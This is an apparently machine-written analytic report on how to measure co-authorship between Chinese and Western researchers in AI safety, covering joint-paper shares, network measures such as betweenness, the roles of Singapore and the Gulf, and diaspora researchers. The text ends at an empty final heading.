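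If Chinese researchers send their work elsewhere, the joint share at NeurIPS could rise or fall. If 2,000 of the 5,290 papers in 2025 had been Chinese-only, and half of those had gone to other conferences while all 141 joint papers stayed, the joint share would have risen from 2.7% to 3.3%. If half the joint papers had left too, it would have fallen to 1.7%. Either change could happen without anyone starting or stopping work with a foreign colleague, so comparing NeurIPS 2026 with NeurIPS 2025 is a bad way to measure collaboration.

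A conference's location may affect its share of joint papers, because researchers who can't get a visa, or whose employer discourages travel to the host country, may submit elsewhere. Joint teams may be more sensitive to location than teams from one country, since the place has to suit both sides. In 2025, EMNLP met in Suzhou and NeurIPS met in San Diego, with satellite events in Mexico City and Copenhagen. NeurIPS is due to meet in Sydney in 2026. Averaging over several years and conferences reduces the effect of location.

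When a researcher in Boston takes a job in Beijing and keeps writing with the old group, their joint papers change from Western-only to China–West. But if the researcher was already writing with colleagues in Beijing, those papers change from China–West to Chinese-only. Such moves are common enough to matter. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, citing *The Economist*, reports that the rate at which Chinese AI researchers return from abroad rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a Carnegie China study which found that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. An analyst would have to follow individual authors over time to detect the effect of these moves.

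ETO omits a pair of countries in any year in which it has fewer than 25 joint papers, because errors in the affiliation data could account for numbers that small. Suppose China and the Netherlands wrote 20 safety papers together one year and 26 the next. The dataset would omit the first year's papers and include the second's, so the sum of China's Western pairs would rise by 26 instead of six. As safety research grows, more pairs will cross the threshold, and collaboration with smaller countries will seem to begin suddenly. The US–China pair is the least likely to be affected.

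### From these figures to multilingual safety

None of the shares above can simply be transferred to multilingual safety, because they depend on how much of each literature comes from China. It makes more sense to split the joint share into two parts:

*X*/*N* = *c* × *q*.

Here *c* is the share of papers with at least one author in China, and *q* is the share of those papers that also have a Western author. According to ETO's figures, *c* is 12% for AI safety, but it is probably much higher for research that includes the Chinese language. In the worked example of ten papers, four of the eight that tested models in Chinese had an author in mainland China. Eight papers are far too few for an estimate, but they suggest the range to try.

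ETO's AI data, with 46,000 joint papers and 300,000 Chinese papers, put *q* at about 15% for American partners, on the generous assumption used earlier. The NeurIPS count would give 7% if authors in China had been on 2,000 papers. Including partners in other Western countries would raise both figures. Western groups that need native speakers might raise *q* further, but Chinese groups that study only Chinese might lower it because they have little need for a foreign partner.

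| Papers with an author in China (*c*) | *q* = 7% | *q* = 15% | *q* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 70% | 5% | 11% | 21% |

The middle column is perhaps the most natural guess, but the data don't rule out the others. The table shows that a joint share of 8% in multilingual safety, more than double the figure for all AI, could come entirely from the field's larger number of Chinese authors. Such a share would therefore not mean that these authors are unusually open to Western partners.

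Only a count of the papers themselves can replace these guesses, and the sample has to be fairly large. If the true joint share were 5%, a random sample of 20 papers would contain no joint papers about 36% of the time. Estimating a 5% share to within 2.5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 290 papers. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications, but only 218 concern language-model safety, and most of those cover only English.

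## Mapping who works with whom, and the place of Singapore and the Gulf

The joint share is the proportion of papers with authors in both China and the West. It doesn't show who those authors are or whether a few institutions account for most of the co-authorship, so analysts use the bylines to build a network of co-authors and their institutions. Much of the interest is in Singapore and the Gulf states, where researchers from China and the West might meet.

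### From bylines to a network

In a co-authorship network, the nodes can be authors, institutions or countries, and a link joins two nodes that appear on the same paper. The weight of a link is usually the number of papers the two nodes share.

The China–West share of links can change a lot depending on whether the nodes are authors, institutions or countries. *MPO*, the 11-author paper from the worked example, creates 55 links between authors, ten between institutions and three between countries. Six of the author links, one of the institution links and one of the country links are China–West, which gives shares of 11%, 10% and 33%.

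Most maps also omit links or nodes below some threshold, because a map of everything is hard to read and a single paper may be an error. In a small literature, a threshold can remove what the analyst wants to see. For example, the Emerging Technology Observatory's minimum of 25 joint papers a year would remove the US–China link from Shrestha and colleagues' corpus on AI bias, which has only 13 US–China papers in total. Even the corpus's strongest link, between the US and the UK with 29 papers, would remain only if at least 25 of them had appeared in one year.

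### Six institutions and one intermediary

Suppose institutions in Beijing, Shanghai and Harbin have each written one paper with each of the other two, and institutions in Boston and London have written one paper together. A university in Singapore has written one paper with each of these institutions except the one in Harbin. That makes eight papers, each with two institutions.

Nobody in China has written with anybody in the West, so every route between the two groups goes through Singapore. Betweenness measures this. For a node *v*, it is

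*b*(*v*) = Σ σₛₜ(*v*) / σₛₜ,

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between nodes *s* and *t*, and σₛₜ(*v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*. The sum covers all pairs that don't include *v*. With six nodes there are ten such pairs, and dividing by ten puts the result between 0 and 1.

Six of the ten pairs consist of one Chinese and one Western institution, and all their shortest paths run through Singapore. The other four pairs have direct links. Singapore's betweenness is therefore 6/10, or 0.60. Beijing's is 0.15 because it lies on half of the shortest paths from Harbin to Singapore, Boston and London. Shanghai lies on the other half.

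If researchers in Beijing, Singapore and Boston write a paper together, the paper links Beijing directly to Boston and gives some pairs in the co-authorship network a route that avoids Singapore.

| Institution | Betweenness before | Betweenness after |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Beijing | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Shanghai | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Boston | 0 | 0.08 |
| Harbin | 0 | 0 |
| London | 0 | 0 |

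Singapore's betweenness score falls by more than half because it took part in the only paper that includes both China and the West. Before that paper, its score was at its highest and the share of joint China–West papers was zero. A high score shows that a place has partners on both sides who don't write with each other, so an analyst who wants to know whether Singapore brings them together has to count three-way papers separately.

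Betweenness is also sensitive to gaps in the corpus. If the search had missed the three-way paper, Singapore would seem more than twice as central as it is.

### What one long author list does

A paper with *n* authors creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links between authors, so papers with long author lists can dominate a co-authorship map. Casper and Mindermann's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the report from a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, sets out which safety problems researchers should work on. If a database treated its 14-member steering committee as co-authors, the report would create 91 links.

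Six of the members work at Western organisations, including the University of California, Berkeley, and the Montreal institute Mila. Five work at Chinese organisations and three at Singaporean ones. The committee alone would therefore produce 6 × 5 = 30 China–West links, as many as 30 papers each with one author in China and one in the West, even though the members ran no experiment together as a committee.

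The 30 links include those of Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI. The organisation is based in Beijing but is also active in Singapore. The event page *AI Governance in Singapore* mentions its July 2025 report on the country's AI safety work. Counting Tse under Singapore would reduce the total to 24.

The previous year's report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio et al., 2025), would have an even larger effect, because it is already in the databases as an ordinary preprint. Its 88 authors create 3,828 co-authorship links, as many as 638 papers with four authors each.

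An analyst can leave such documents out of the corpus, or give each paper a total weight of one and divide it equally among its links. Under the second method, the committee's China–West links add up to 30/91, or about a third of one paper. Removing people with only one paper would help much less, since prominent researchers who sit on committees tend to have more than one.

The problem also affects published figures. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* measures international collaboration as the share of all author pairs that cross a border. That share peaked at 36% for AI in 2015–2019, and the United States and China were the most frequent pair of countries, with about 12.4%. By this method, *MPO* contributes 34 cross-border pairs, while a paper by one author in Beijing and one in Boston contributes a single pair. The 12.4% is therefore not comparable with the estimate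 that 3% to 4% of AI papers have authors in both countries.

### Safety and ethics researchers at 12 conferences

The most detailed co-authorship network for AI safety is in *Mind the Gap!*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. They wanted to know how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to filter out papers that weren't really about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

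They tested the language model's decisions on 120 papers. The two human annotators agreed on 111 of them, which is high, but the paper reports this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Since 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, the figure seems to be plain agreement, without kappa's correction for chance.

Papers that matched only safety keywords are classed as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Authors are classified the same way, based on all their papers. Multilingual safety research would be divided between safety and ethics, because "jailbreaking" and "guardrails" are on the safety list while "hate speech" and "gender bias" are on the ethics list.

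Before analysing the author network, Roytburg and Miller removed everyone with only one paper in the corpus. This left 4,564 authors, or 22% of the original number, and changed the composition of the sample.

| Authors | All | With two or more papers | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 9,634 | 1,233 | 13% |
| Pure ethics | 7,264 | 1,003 | 14% |
| Mixed | 3,792 | 2,328 | 61% |

Excluding authors with only one paper raised the share of mixed authors from 18% to 51%, presumably because someone with several papers has more chances to match words from both lists. The exclusion makes sense for the researchers' question, because keeping single-paper authors would make the two communities look more separate than they are. An author whose only paper is a pure safety paper is automatically counted as a pure safety author, as is every co-author who has no other paper.

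That reason doesn't apply to a study of China and the West, because an author's country doesn't depend on the topic of the paper. Removing one-paper authors from such a study would mostly lose collaborations. *MPO*, for example, has only one Western author, at Monash. If that author had no other paper in the corpus, removing them would erase all of the paper's China–West links. This filter would be especially likely to remove students, visitors and native speakers who join a single project.

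In the remaining network, 83.1% of links joined authors of the same kind. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. Since the overall figure is higher than both, the links of mixed authors must have been counted differently in it, so the three percentages are hard to compare.

Roytburg and Miller also asked how much the contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. They describe this as a fragile structure that relies on a few brokers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and left the network unchanged, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people have very many co-authors. China–West contact would probably appear to depend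 on a few brokers for the same reason, and shuffling the country labels in the same way would show whether those brokers mattered more than expected.

The evidence on distance is also mixed. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs could, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

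The study has no data on countries or affiliations, so it can't isolate China–West links. Adding these data would be feasible, because Roytburg and Miller plan to release their filtered dataset and already used OpenAlex, which records affiliations, to find missing abstracts. Someone could then replace the safety and ethics labels with "China" and "West", restore the authors with only one paper, and run the same tests.

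### The country network for all AI

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, by Luca Gallo, Riccardo Di Clemente and Balázs Lengyel, has the country data that *Mind the Gap!* lacks, but it covers all of AI. The researchers compare the number of joint papers for each pair of countries with the number in 500 random networks generated for each year (see the section on joint shares).

In 2021 Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France, and Tunisia wrote 52. But those papers made up 5% of Italy's international collaborations and 15% of Tunisia's, so France matters much more to Tunisia than the raw counts suggest.

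Averaged over 2017–2021, the United States had significant links (a *z*-score above 2) with 46 countries and China with 17, although both had a similar number of international papers. China's partners were mostly neighbours or places with strong historical ties to it, such as Pakistan, Vietnam and Hong Kong (which the study treats separately from China). The American partners were spread across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia.

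These figures count countries, so they don't mean that the United States collaborated nearly three times as much. The link between the United States and China isn't significant, even though they have written more AI papers together than any other pair of countries since 2008. The figures do suggest that China's partnerships were concentrated in fewer places. This is consistent with a Nature Index report on 2019–2023, which, according to Ling Xin in the *South China Morning Post*, found China's AI research relatively "decoupled" from US-led networks, with weaker international ties than Britain or Germany.

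Gallo and colleagues also tracked how the significance of each link changed from 2000 to 2021, using both joint papers and citations. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both, and the researchers see them as bridges. Singapore, India, Poland, South Korea and Taiwan moved closer to China and away from the United States.

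India's link with the United States declined sharply but was still significant in 2017–2021. Singapore's link could also still be significant, even if it has weakened.

Which countries count as bridges also depends on the statistical model. The researchers repeated the analysis with random networks made by repeatedly swapping links, and no country moved closer to both sides. They trust their main method more, because swapping can fail to mix the heaviest links properly. Singapore's result under the swapping method is unclear because the figure caption lists it among the countries that moved away from the United States, but the text does not. The caption also lists countries that moved closer to both sides, which contradicts the text, so it may be left over from an earlier figure.

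### Where the China–West links in safety show up

Both network studies therefore lack something essential. *Mind the Gap!* covers safety without countries, and Gallo and colleagues cover countries without safety.

Bucknall and colleagues and the Emerging Technology Observatory report safety co-authorship by country pair, so their data can't show whether a third country brings Chinese and Western researchers together. Suppose researchers in Singapore had written 600 safety papers, including 300 with co-authors in China and 200 with co-authors in the United States. Anywhere from 0 to 200 of those papers could have had co-authors from all three countries.

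The pair counts by Shrestha and colleagues for research on AI bias are more useful because the corpus is close to the subject and small enough for the counts to put tight limits on the China–West total. Authors in China wrote 13 papers with co-authors in the United States, five with co-authors in Britain, and three each with co-authors in Italy and Hong Kong. At least 13 of the roughly 690 papers in the corpus, or about 1.9%, are therefore China–West. If no paper belongs to two of the Western pairs, the total is 21, or 3.0%. Smaller pairs that the paper doesn't name could add a few more.

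China appears on 60 papers in that corpus, so 22% to 35% of the Chinese papers had an American, British or Italian co-author. That is more than the 15% estimated earlier for American partners in AI as a whole, and it makes the middle and right-hand columns of the table at the end of the previous section more plausible than the left one. But the corpus has 13 US–China papers and would have about 34 if American and Chinese authorship were independent, so the higher share doesn't indicate unusual openness between the US and China.

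Singapore isn't among China's main partners in bias research. The two presumably share no more than three papers in that field, far fewer than China shares with the United States. In this literature, at least, most contact between China and the West appears to be direct.

### Singapore

In ETO's data on AI safety for 2019–2024, Singapore is outside the top ten countries by number of papers, so it has at most 931, the total for tenth-placed Japan. But it ranks seventh for top-cited papers, with 165, ahead of India and Italy. So at least about 18% of its safety papers are top-cited, compared with about 14% for both the United States and China. Nanyang Technological University has 75 of the 165 and ranks ninth among organisations worldwide.

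This would fit the idea that Singapore is a bridge between the US and China, since US–China papers get more citations than papers by either country alone, and a three-way paper would give Singapore full credit. Good universities in Singapore would explain it equally well. Australia's rate, at 19%, is also well above the American and Chinese rates. The tables don't list partners, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

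The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Singapore's AI research collaboration with China more than doubled* reports that, across AI as a whole, Singapore has produced more than 10,000 joint papers with China since 2010, almost twice as many as with the United States. The number of papers with China grew by about 120% between 2016 and 2021, while the number with the United States may have levelled off around 2020. Singapore was China's fifth-largest partner.

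According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Singapore's no exception*, collaboration with China grew faster over the same years in South Korea, Australia and Taiwan than in Singapore, and only slightly more slowly in Japan. This makes it less likely that Singapore's growth came from researchers who met there because they found it harder to work together directly. Singapore differed from the others in 2016, when it already had more co-authored papers with China than with the United States. Australia and Japan reached that point only by 2021, and Taiwan and South Korea hadn't reached it.

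Singapore's closeness to China predates the recent tensions, or at least their effects on publications. These data don't cover the years after 2021, so they can't rule out that Singapore has acted as an intermediary since then.

There is better evidence that Singapore brings people together through activities that don't produce research papers. The steering committee of the 2026 consensus had five members from Chinese organisations and six from Western ones, and the report drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) also describes a challenge in which participants from 14 countries across the Asia-Pacific tested AI applications for data leaks in English and regional languages. It ran a joint test of AI agents with its South Korean counterpart as well. Such contact may eventually lead to co-authored work, but nobody has traced whether it does.

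### The Gulf

There is much less evidence on the Gulf. No Gulf country or institution appears in any of ETO's top tens for AI safety. The tenth-ranked country for top-cited papers has 99 and the tenth-ranked organisation has 73, so the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can each have at most 99, and each of their universities at most 73, and possibly far fewer.

Most of what is known about the Gulf's role concerns who works there. Masa Rick, in *China and the Middle East*, an article by an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes figures from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia showing that about 20% of its students, 34% of its postdoctoral researchers and 9% of its distinguished faculty were from mainland China. Eric Xing, president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, is an American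 computer scientist born in China.

These figures describe researchers' origins and don't establish co-authorship with institutions in China. If a postdoc at KAUST writes a paper with a former supervisor in Beijing, it still belongs to the remainder unless someone at a Western institution is also a co-author. A large Chinese presence in the Gulf could therefore produce many links to China but no China–West papers.

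In Gallo and colleagues' country network, Saudi Arabia moved closer to China under both alternative models and away from the United States under one. The network covers all of AI, not just language-model safety, and it suggests that Saudi Arabia is more a partner of China than a place where Chinese and Western researchers work together.

Gulf companies have also had political reasons to choose between Chinese and Western partners. American officials raised concerns about the Chinese ties of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and its chief executive, Xiao Peng, announced that the company would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he said, according to Masa Rick. He was talking about business, and universities may have more freedom. G42 is the only Gulf organisation listed among the contributors to the 2026 Singapore consensus.

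Nobody seems to have counted how many multilingual safety papers from MBZUAI, KAUST or other Gulf institutions have co-authors in both China and the West. In the ten-paper example, MBZUAI appears once, on the Chinese version of *Do-Not-Answer*, which has co-authors in both regions, and KAUST doesn't appear. One paper is too few to estimate what share of Gulf papers have such co-authors.

### Bridge or host

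A third-country institution acts as a bridge if its researchers bring together people working in China and the West. It acts as a host if Chinese companies have offices there, or researchers from China have taken jobs there, and their papers would have been much the same if written elsewhere. Bridges and hosts can produce the same country totals. For example, a paper by Alibaba staff in Singapore and Hangzhou would count as collaboration between Singapore and China, although everyone on it worked for one company.

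Four papers in the worked example list a Singaporean or Gulf institution, and the difference is hard to tell even from their complete bylines.

| Paper | Singaporean or Gulf institutions | Authors in China | Authors in the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | DAMO Academy Singapore, Nanyang | Yes | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three universities in Singapore | Yes | One |
| Lim and colleagues | GovTech Singapore, one university | None | None |
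| Wang and colleagues | MBZUAI | Yes | One, who also lists MBZUAI |

Singapore fits the description of a host well in the paper by Deng and colleagues. Three of the four authors list the Singapore branch of Alibaba's research arm, and none lists a Western institution. Singapore could have been a bridge for *MPO*, by Zhao and colleagues, if the authors there introduced the teams in Harbin and at Monash. The byline doesn't show whether they did, and the paper would still be China–West without them.

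The Chinese dataset paper by Wang and colleagues counts as China–West only because one author, Timothy Baldwin, lists Melbourne as well as MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. The Abu Dhabi group wrote it with someone at Tsinghua, so it is better evidence of a link between the Gulf and China than of collaboration between China and the West.

Both China–West papers in the example include a Singaporean or Gulf institution. This is less striking than it would be in a random sample, because the ten papers were chosen as difficult cases, and papers with third-country institutions are more likely to be difficult.

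A larger corpus would allow a proper test of whether Singapore acts as a bridge. If it does, papers with an author in China should be more likely to have a Western author when they also have an author in Singapore. The papers compared should have similar numbers of authors, because a paper with 20 authors is more likely than one with three to include any given country. OpenAlex, which lists every affiliation on a paper, and CSET's safety labels together provide the necessary data.

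For now, the data describe Singapore slightly better as a host than as a bridge. Singapore has long written more AI papers with China than with the United States, has moved further towards China, and has offices of Chinese technology companies. But it has also written thousands of papers with Americans, and nobody has published the number of papers with co-authors from all three countries. A high number would be the strongest evidence for a bridge. The data on safety research in the Gulf are too sparse to favour either description.

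Counting company labs under the country where the company is headquartered would show how much of Singapore's collaboration with China takes place inside Chinese companies. If Singapore's total with China then fell sharply, Singapore would look more like a host for Chinese company labs. Affiliations can't identify researchers who moved from China to a university in Singapore or Abu Dhabi, because they list the same affiliation as their colleagues.

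## Tracing the role of diaspora researchers

Diaspora researchers, who grew up or trained in China and work at institutions elsewhere, are as hard to identify in the West as in Singapore and the Gulf. A paper by a Chinese-trained researcher in California and a former classmate in Beijing counts as China–West, while a paper by two Chinese-trained researchers in California counts as Western-only.

Diaspora researchers' moves can also turn existing work into joint papers. *State Level Representation of Chinese Scholars Mobility* (2024), which covers moves between China and the United States from 2009 to 2018, describes researchers who listed a new address on work they did with a former colleague in China.

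### Education and career records

The most reliable way to identify diaspora researchers is to check their education and work history in the CVs and profiles they publish. Analysts usually treat the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough sign of origin, but this misclassifies people who grew up in China and took their first degree in the United States.

Researching individual careers is slow, so analysts tend to work with samples. For *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), the think tank MacroPolo identified 1,087 of the 3,824 authors at the 2018 NeurIPS conference as having Chinese surnames, then researched the careers of 69 of them, drawn at random. It estimated that 955 of the 3,824 were Chinese-born, which implies that about 88% of those with Chinese surnames were born in China, give or take eight percentage points. The sample excluded Chinese-born authors with other surnames.

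The same study put 59% of the Chinese-born authors at American institutions. But it classified company labs by headquarters, so the figure may include people at Microsoft's Beijing lab who never left China.

### Earlier affiliations

Publication databases make much larger counts possible. An author whose first papers list a Chinese institution and whose later ones list an American one has probably moved. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of China's Science System* (Cao, Baas and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to the Scopus database and found about 13,770 researchers who had started publishing in China and were publishing in the United States in 2017.

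The method misses people who moved before their first paper. Cao and colleagues note that in 2003, 75% of the Chinese-origin PhD holders working in the United States had earned their doctorates there. Many of them would have published nothing in China, so a database can't distinguish them from researchers who grew up in America.

Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, avoided this problem by starting with American doctoral dissertations and linking them to the graduates' later papers. Among AI graduates who kept publishing, 20–30% had left the United States within 15 years. The linked records don't separate Chinese graduates from others, so the figure includes Americans who moved abroad.

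### Surname lists

Surname lists are the easiest method to use but the least reliable. A surname is evidence of ancestry, not of where someone trained, so a list can miss diaspora researchers and wrongly include other people.

In *Surname lists to identify South Asian and Chinese ethnicity from secondary data*, Shah, Chiu and colleagues (2010) compared a list of 1,133 Chinese surnames with the self-described ethnicity of nearly 70,000 people in Ontario. The list identified 80.2% of those who described themselves as Chinese. Of the people it flagged, 91.9% described themselves as Chinese, but the figure fell to 77.8% among those born in Canada.

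Some surnames belong to several groups, and experts disagree about which to leave out. The Ontario list includes Ko and Tan, while the list described in *Operationalizing racialized exposures in historical research on anti-Asian racism and health* excludes both because they are common in more than one Asian group.

These tests also overstate how accurately the method identifies diaspora researchers. A Canadian of Chinese descent who never studied in China counts as a correct result in the Ontario test but would be an error in a study of diaspora researchers.

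Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list flags 80% of Chinese-trained authors and 5% of everyone else. If *p* is the true share of Chinese-trained authors, the estimated share will be

*e* = 0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*).

The table applies this to three groups of 1,000 authors at Western institutions.

| Group | Chinese-trained | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
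| Authors of China–West papers | 600 | 480 | 20 | 50% |
| Authors of all papers | 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| Authors in one small subfield | 20 | 16 | 49 | 6.5% |

The two errors happen to cancel for authors on all papers. For authors on China–West papers, the estimate is ten percentage points too low. For the subfield, it is more than three times the true share, and three quarters of the people flagged are flagged wrongly. The list also makes the groups look more alike than they are. The true share among authors on China–West papers is three times the share among all authors, but the estimated share is only two and a half times as high.

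An analyst who knows the error rates can solve the equation for *p* to correct the estimate, but the rates differ from place to place. In Singapore, where most citizens are of Chinese descent, the list would flag many researchers who grew up and trained locally.

Estimates for science as a whole can depend heavily on the method. *Creating and Connecting US and China Science* (Xie and Freeman, 2023) estimates that researchers who had returned from the United States contributed to 38% of Chinese papers in 2018. Cao and colleagues attribute only 5.1% of China's 2017 papers to such returnees, although both studies used Scopus. Some of the difference may come from fractional counting, which Cao and colleagues used for at least some of their shares. Xie and Freeman also estimate that diaspora researchers contributed to 27% of American papers, but they identified those researchers largely by name,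 so that figure may contain both kinds of error.

### The nanotechnology study

In *The Role of Chinese-American Scientists in China-US Scientific Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2012) used a database to find nanotechnology authors and then checked their careers individually. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI safety, so this older study is the best model available.

They started with nanotechnology papers from 2007 to 2010 in Web of Science, another publication database. The period begins in 2007 because that was when the database began linking authors to addresses and giving full names. They excluded papers with Hong Kong addresses and papers on which any author listed more than one address. They also separated authors with identical names, including eight people who shared one name.

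This left 141 authors with at least ten papers in the US–China dataset. The team confirmed that 56 worked in China, 83 in the United States, and one each in Japan and Singapore. They classified someone as Chinese-American if the person was born in mainland China, took a first degree there, and worked full-time in the United States after a doctorate or postdoctoral position in the United States. Of the 83 authors in the United States, 69 (83%) met this definition.

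The other 17% is 14 people out of 83, though the paper presents it as the share of collaboration between Chinese scientists and Americans of other backgrounds. The study doesn't report how many papers those 14 people wrote. It also covers only the most prolific authors, who could be quite different from the people behind a typical joint paper.

Chinese-trained authors were also prominent among the best-connected people. The study lists 22 authors in the United States with high betweenness in the co-author network. According to the text, 20 of them took their first degree in mainland China, but the table shows 19 and leaves one author's education blank.

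Of the 69 Chinese-American authors, 30 also held visiting, adjunct or chair positions at Chinese institutions. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that China's recruitment programmes contributed a lot to collaboration. That may be right, but universities might also offer these positions to people who already work with their staff. Excluding papers with double addresses probably removed some work by researchers who list these positions, so the study may understate these researchers' role.

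### Where Chinese-trained AI researchers work now

The newest career data cover AI as a whole. None of the studies below reports separate figures for safety research, let alone multilingual safety.

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up a sample of NeurIPS 2019 authors. Exactly 100 of them had a first degree from China and worked or studied at an American institution in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. If the 100 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share who stayed would be 79% to 92%.

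The Economist checked the education of almost 4,000 authors from a random sample of 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Of those with a first degree from China, 68% had stayed there, compared with roughly a third in 2019. Although the United States has kept most of the Chinese-trained researchers it had, a growing share of the next generation is staying in China.

The gap between The Economist's 28% return rate for Chinese researchers with graduate degrees from abroad and the ten out of 100 in Sheehan and Zhuang's study may come from how each chose its researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang followed particular people, while The Economist looked at whoever published at NeurIPS in 2025. Researchers who join secretive company labs may stop publishing, and 41 of the 87 who stayed now work for American companies. If 15 of 100 researchers returned to China and all kept publishing at NeurIPS, while only half of the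 other 85 did, NeurIPS data would show a return rate of 26% instead of the true 15%.

This also limits what the high stay rate implies for co-authorship. A researcher who has moved from a university to a company may still live in California but no longer write papers with anyone in Beijing.

In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of researchers credited on seven papers from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. That percentage is weak evidence about return rates in general, since people who write papers for a company in China are more likely than others to live there. The 145 authors are better evidence that an important Chinese lab can recruit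 much of its staff from people without foreign training. Future researchers could therefore have fewer former colleagues in the West.

### Who they write with

The best evidence on papers, rather than careers, comes from AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. They used earlier affiliations to follow about 363,000 AI scientists between 2000 and 2021, and compared US-based scientists who had moved from China with others with similar career lengths, output and citations. Of those who had moved, 42.2% later collaborated with someone in China, compared with 1.5% of the others. For moves from the United States to China, the figures were 54.5% and 2.8%.

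Among scientists who had moved to the United States, the rate rose from 45% just after the move to 51% a decade later. Among those who had moved to China, it fell from 57% to 36%.

The 1.5% is surprisingly low. Based on the paper counts used earlier, about a fifth of American AI papers had a Chinese co-author around 2021. AlShebli and colleagues may have defined the rate more narrowly than it sounds, so the gap between the two groups is more trustworthy than either percentage.

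The study also does not show what creates the ties. People who came to the United States before publishing have no earlier Chinese affiliation, so they are presumably in the comparison group. If they made up a quarter of that group and did all of its work with China, their rate would be 6%, a seventh of the rate for people who had published in China first. This would suggest that former co-authors matter more than former classmates. The nanotechnology study suggests the opposite, because 17 of the best-connected Chinese-trained authors had earned their doctorates in the United States.

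The press report *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) cites the finding about the 87 researchers alongside a study by alphaXiv, a company that tracks AI papers. According to the study, Microsoft has written at least 92 prominent papers with Chinese organisations since 2018, more than any other company. These figures are by organisation, so they do not show how many of the papers had a Chinese-trained author in the United States. Some of the papers may have come from researchers living in China, where Microsoft has long run research labs.

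### Personal ties or large numbers

One explanation for these patterns is that diaspora researchers make most China–West papers possible, because they know people on both sides and can work in both languages. Another is that they appear on so many joint papers mainly because so many AI researchers trained in China. Stanford HAI mentions both the size of the two research systems and the ties Chinese researchers keep from their American training, but does not separate the effects of these factors.

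A high share of joint papers with a diaspora author would not settle the question. According to The Economist, roughly 35% of NeurIPS 2025 authors at American institutions had a first degree from China. Suppose a joint paper has four authors in the United States, each drawn at random from this group. The chance that at least one of them trained in China is

1 − 0.65⁴ ≈ 82%.

Four in five joint papers would then have a diaspora author even if nobody's background had anything to do with the collaboration.

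The number of China-trained researchers in the United States cannot alone explain the nanotechnology result, though. Even if half of all nanotechnology researchers in the country had trained in China, which is almost certainly an overestimate, those researchers would have been about five times as likely as their colleagues to reach ten joint papers. If the share had been 27%, as it was among NeurIPS 2019 authors at American institutions, they would have been 13 times as likely. Together with the gap that AlShebli and colleagues found, this is fairly strong evidence that personal background affects who co-authors papers with researchers in China.

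The available estimates are far from agreement on whether diaspora researchers make *most* joint papers possible. Cao and colleagues attribute only 8% of China's international papers in 2017 to researchers who had moved from China to the United States. That figure understates the diaspora's share of US–China papers because it includes papers with every other country, uses fractional counting and misses people who moved as students.

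Returnees complicate the comparison further. If a returnee in Beijing writes with a former supervisor in Boston who has never lived in China, the paper depends on a personal tie but has no diaspora author. Cao and colleagues attribute 10% of China's international papers to people who had returned from the United States, slightly more than they attribute to people who had moved there.

In multilingual safety research, diaspora researchers could even lower the share of China–West co-authored papers. A Western group with a Chinese-speaking member has less need for a partner in China, and if it works alone, the paper will be Western-only. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

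Separating these explanations would require career records for researchers on the US–China papers and on a comparison set. American papers with British co-authors would work well for comparison if they matched the US–China papers in year, topic and number of US-based authors. If Chinese-trained authors were equally common in both sets, their large numbers would be enough to explain their presence. If they were much more common on the US–China papers, ties or language would have to play some part.

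Analysts would then need to know whether the co-authors had met before, for example at the same university or on an earlier paper. They could also check whether a Western group's joint papers with China stop after a diaspora researcher leaves. If they do, and those of similar groups continue, that researcher was probably essential to the collaboration. A short survey asking authors how they met would help, since bylines don't show this.

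Shrestha and colleagues' corpus on AI bias would be a manageable place to start, but it has so few US–China papers that only a very large difference would show up.

### Protecting the people counted

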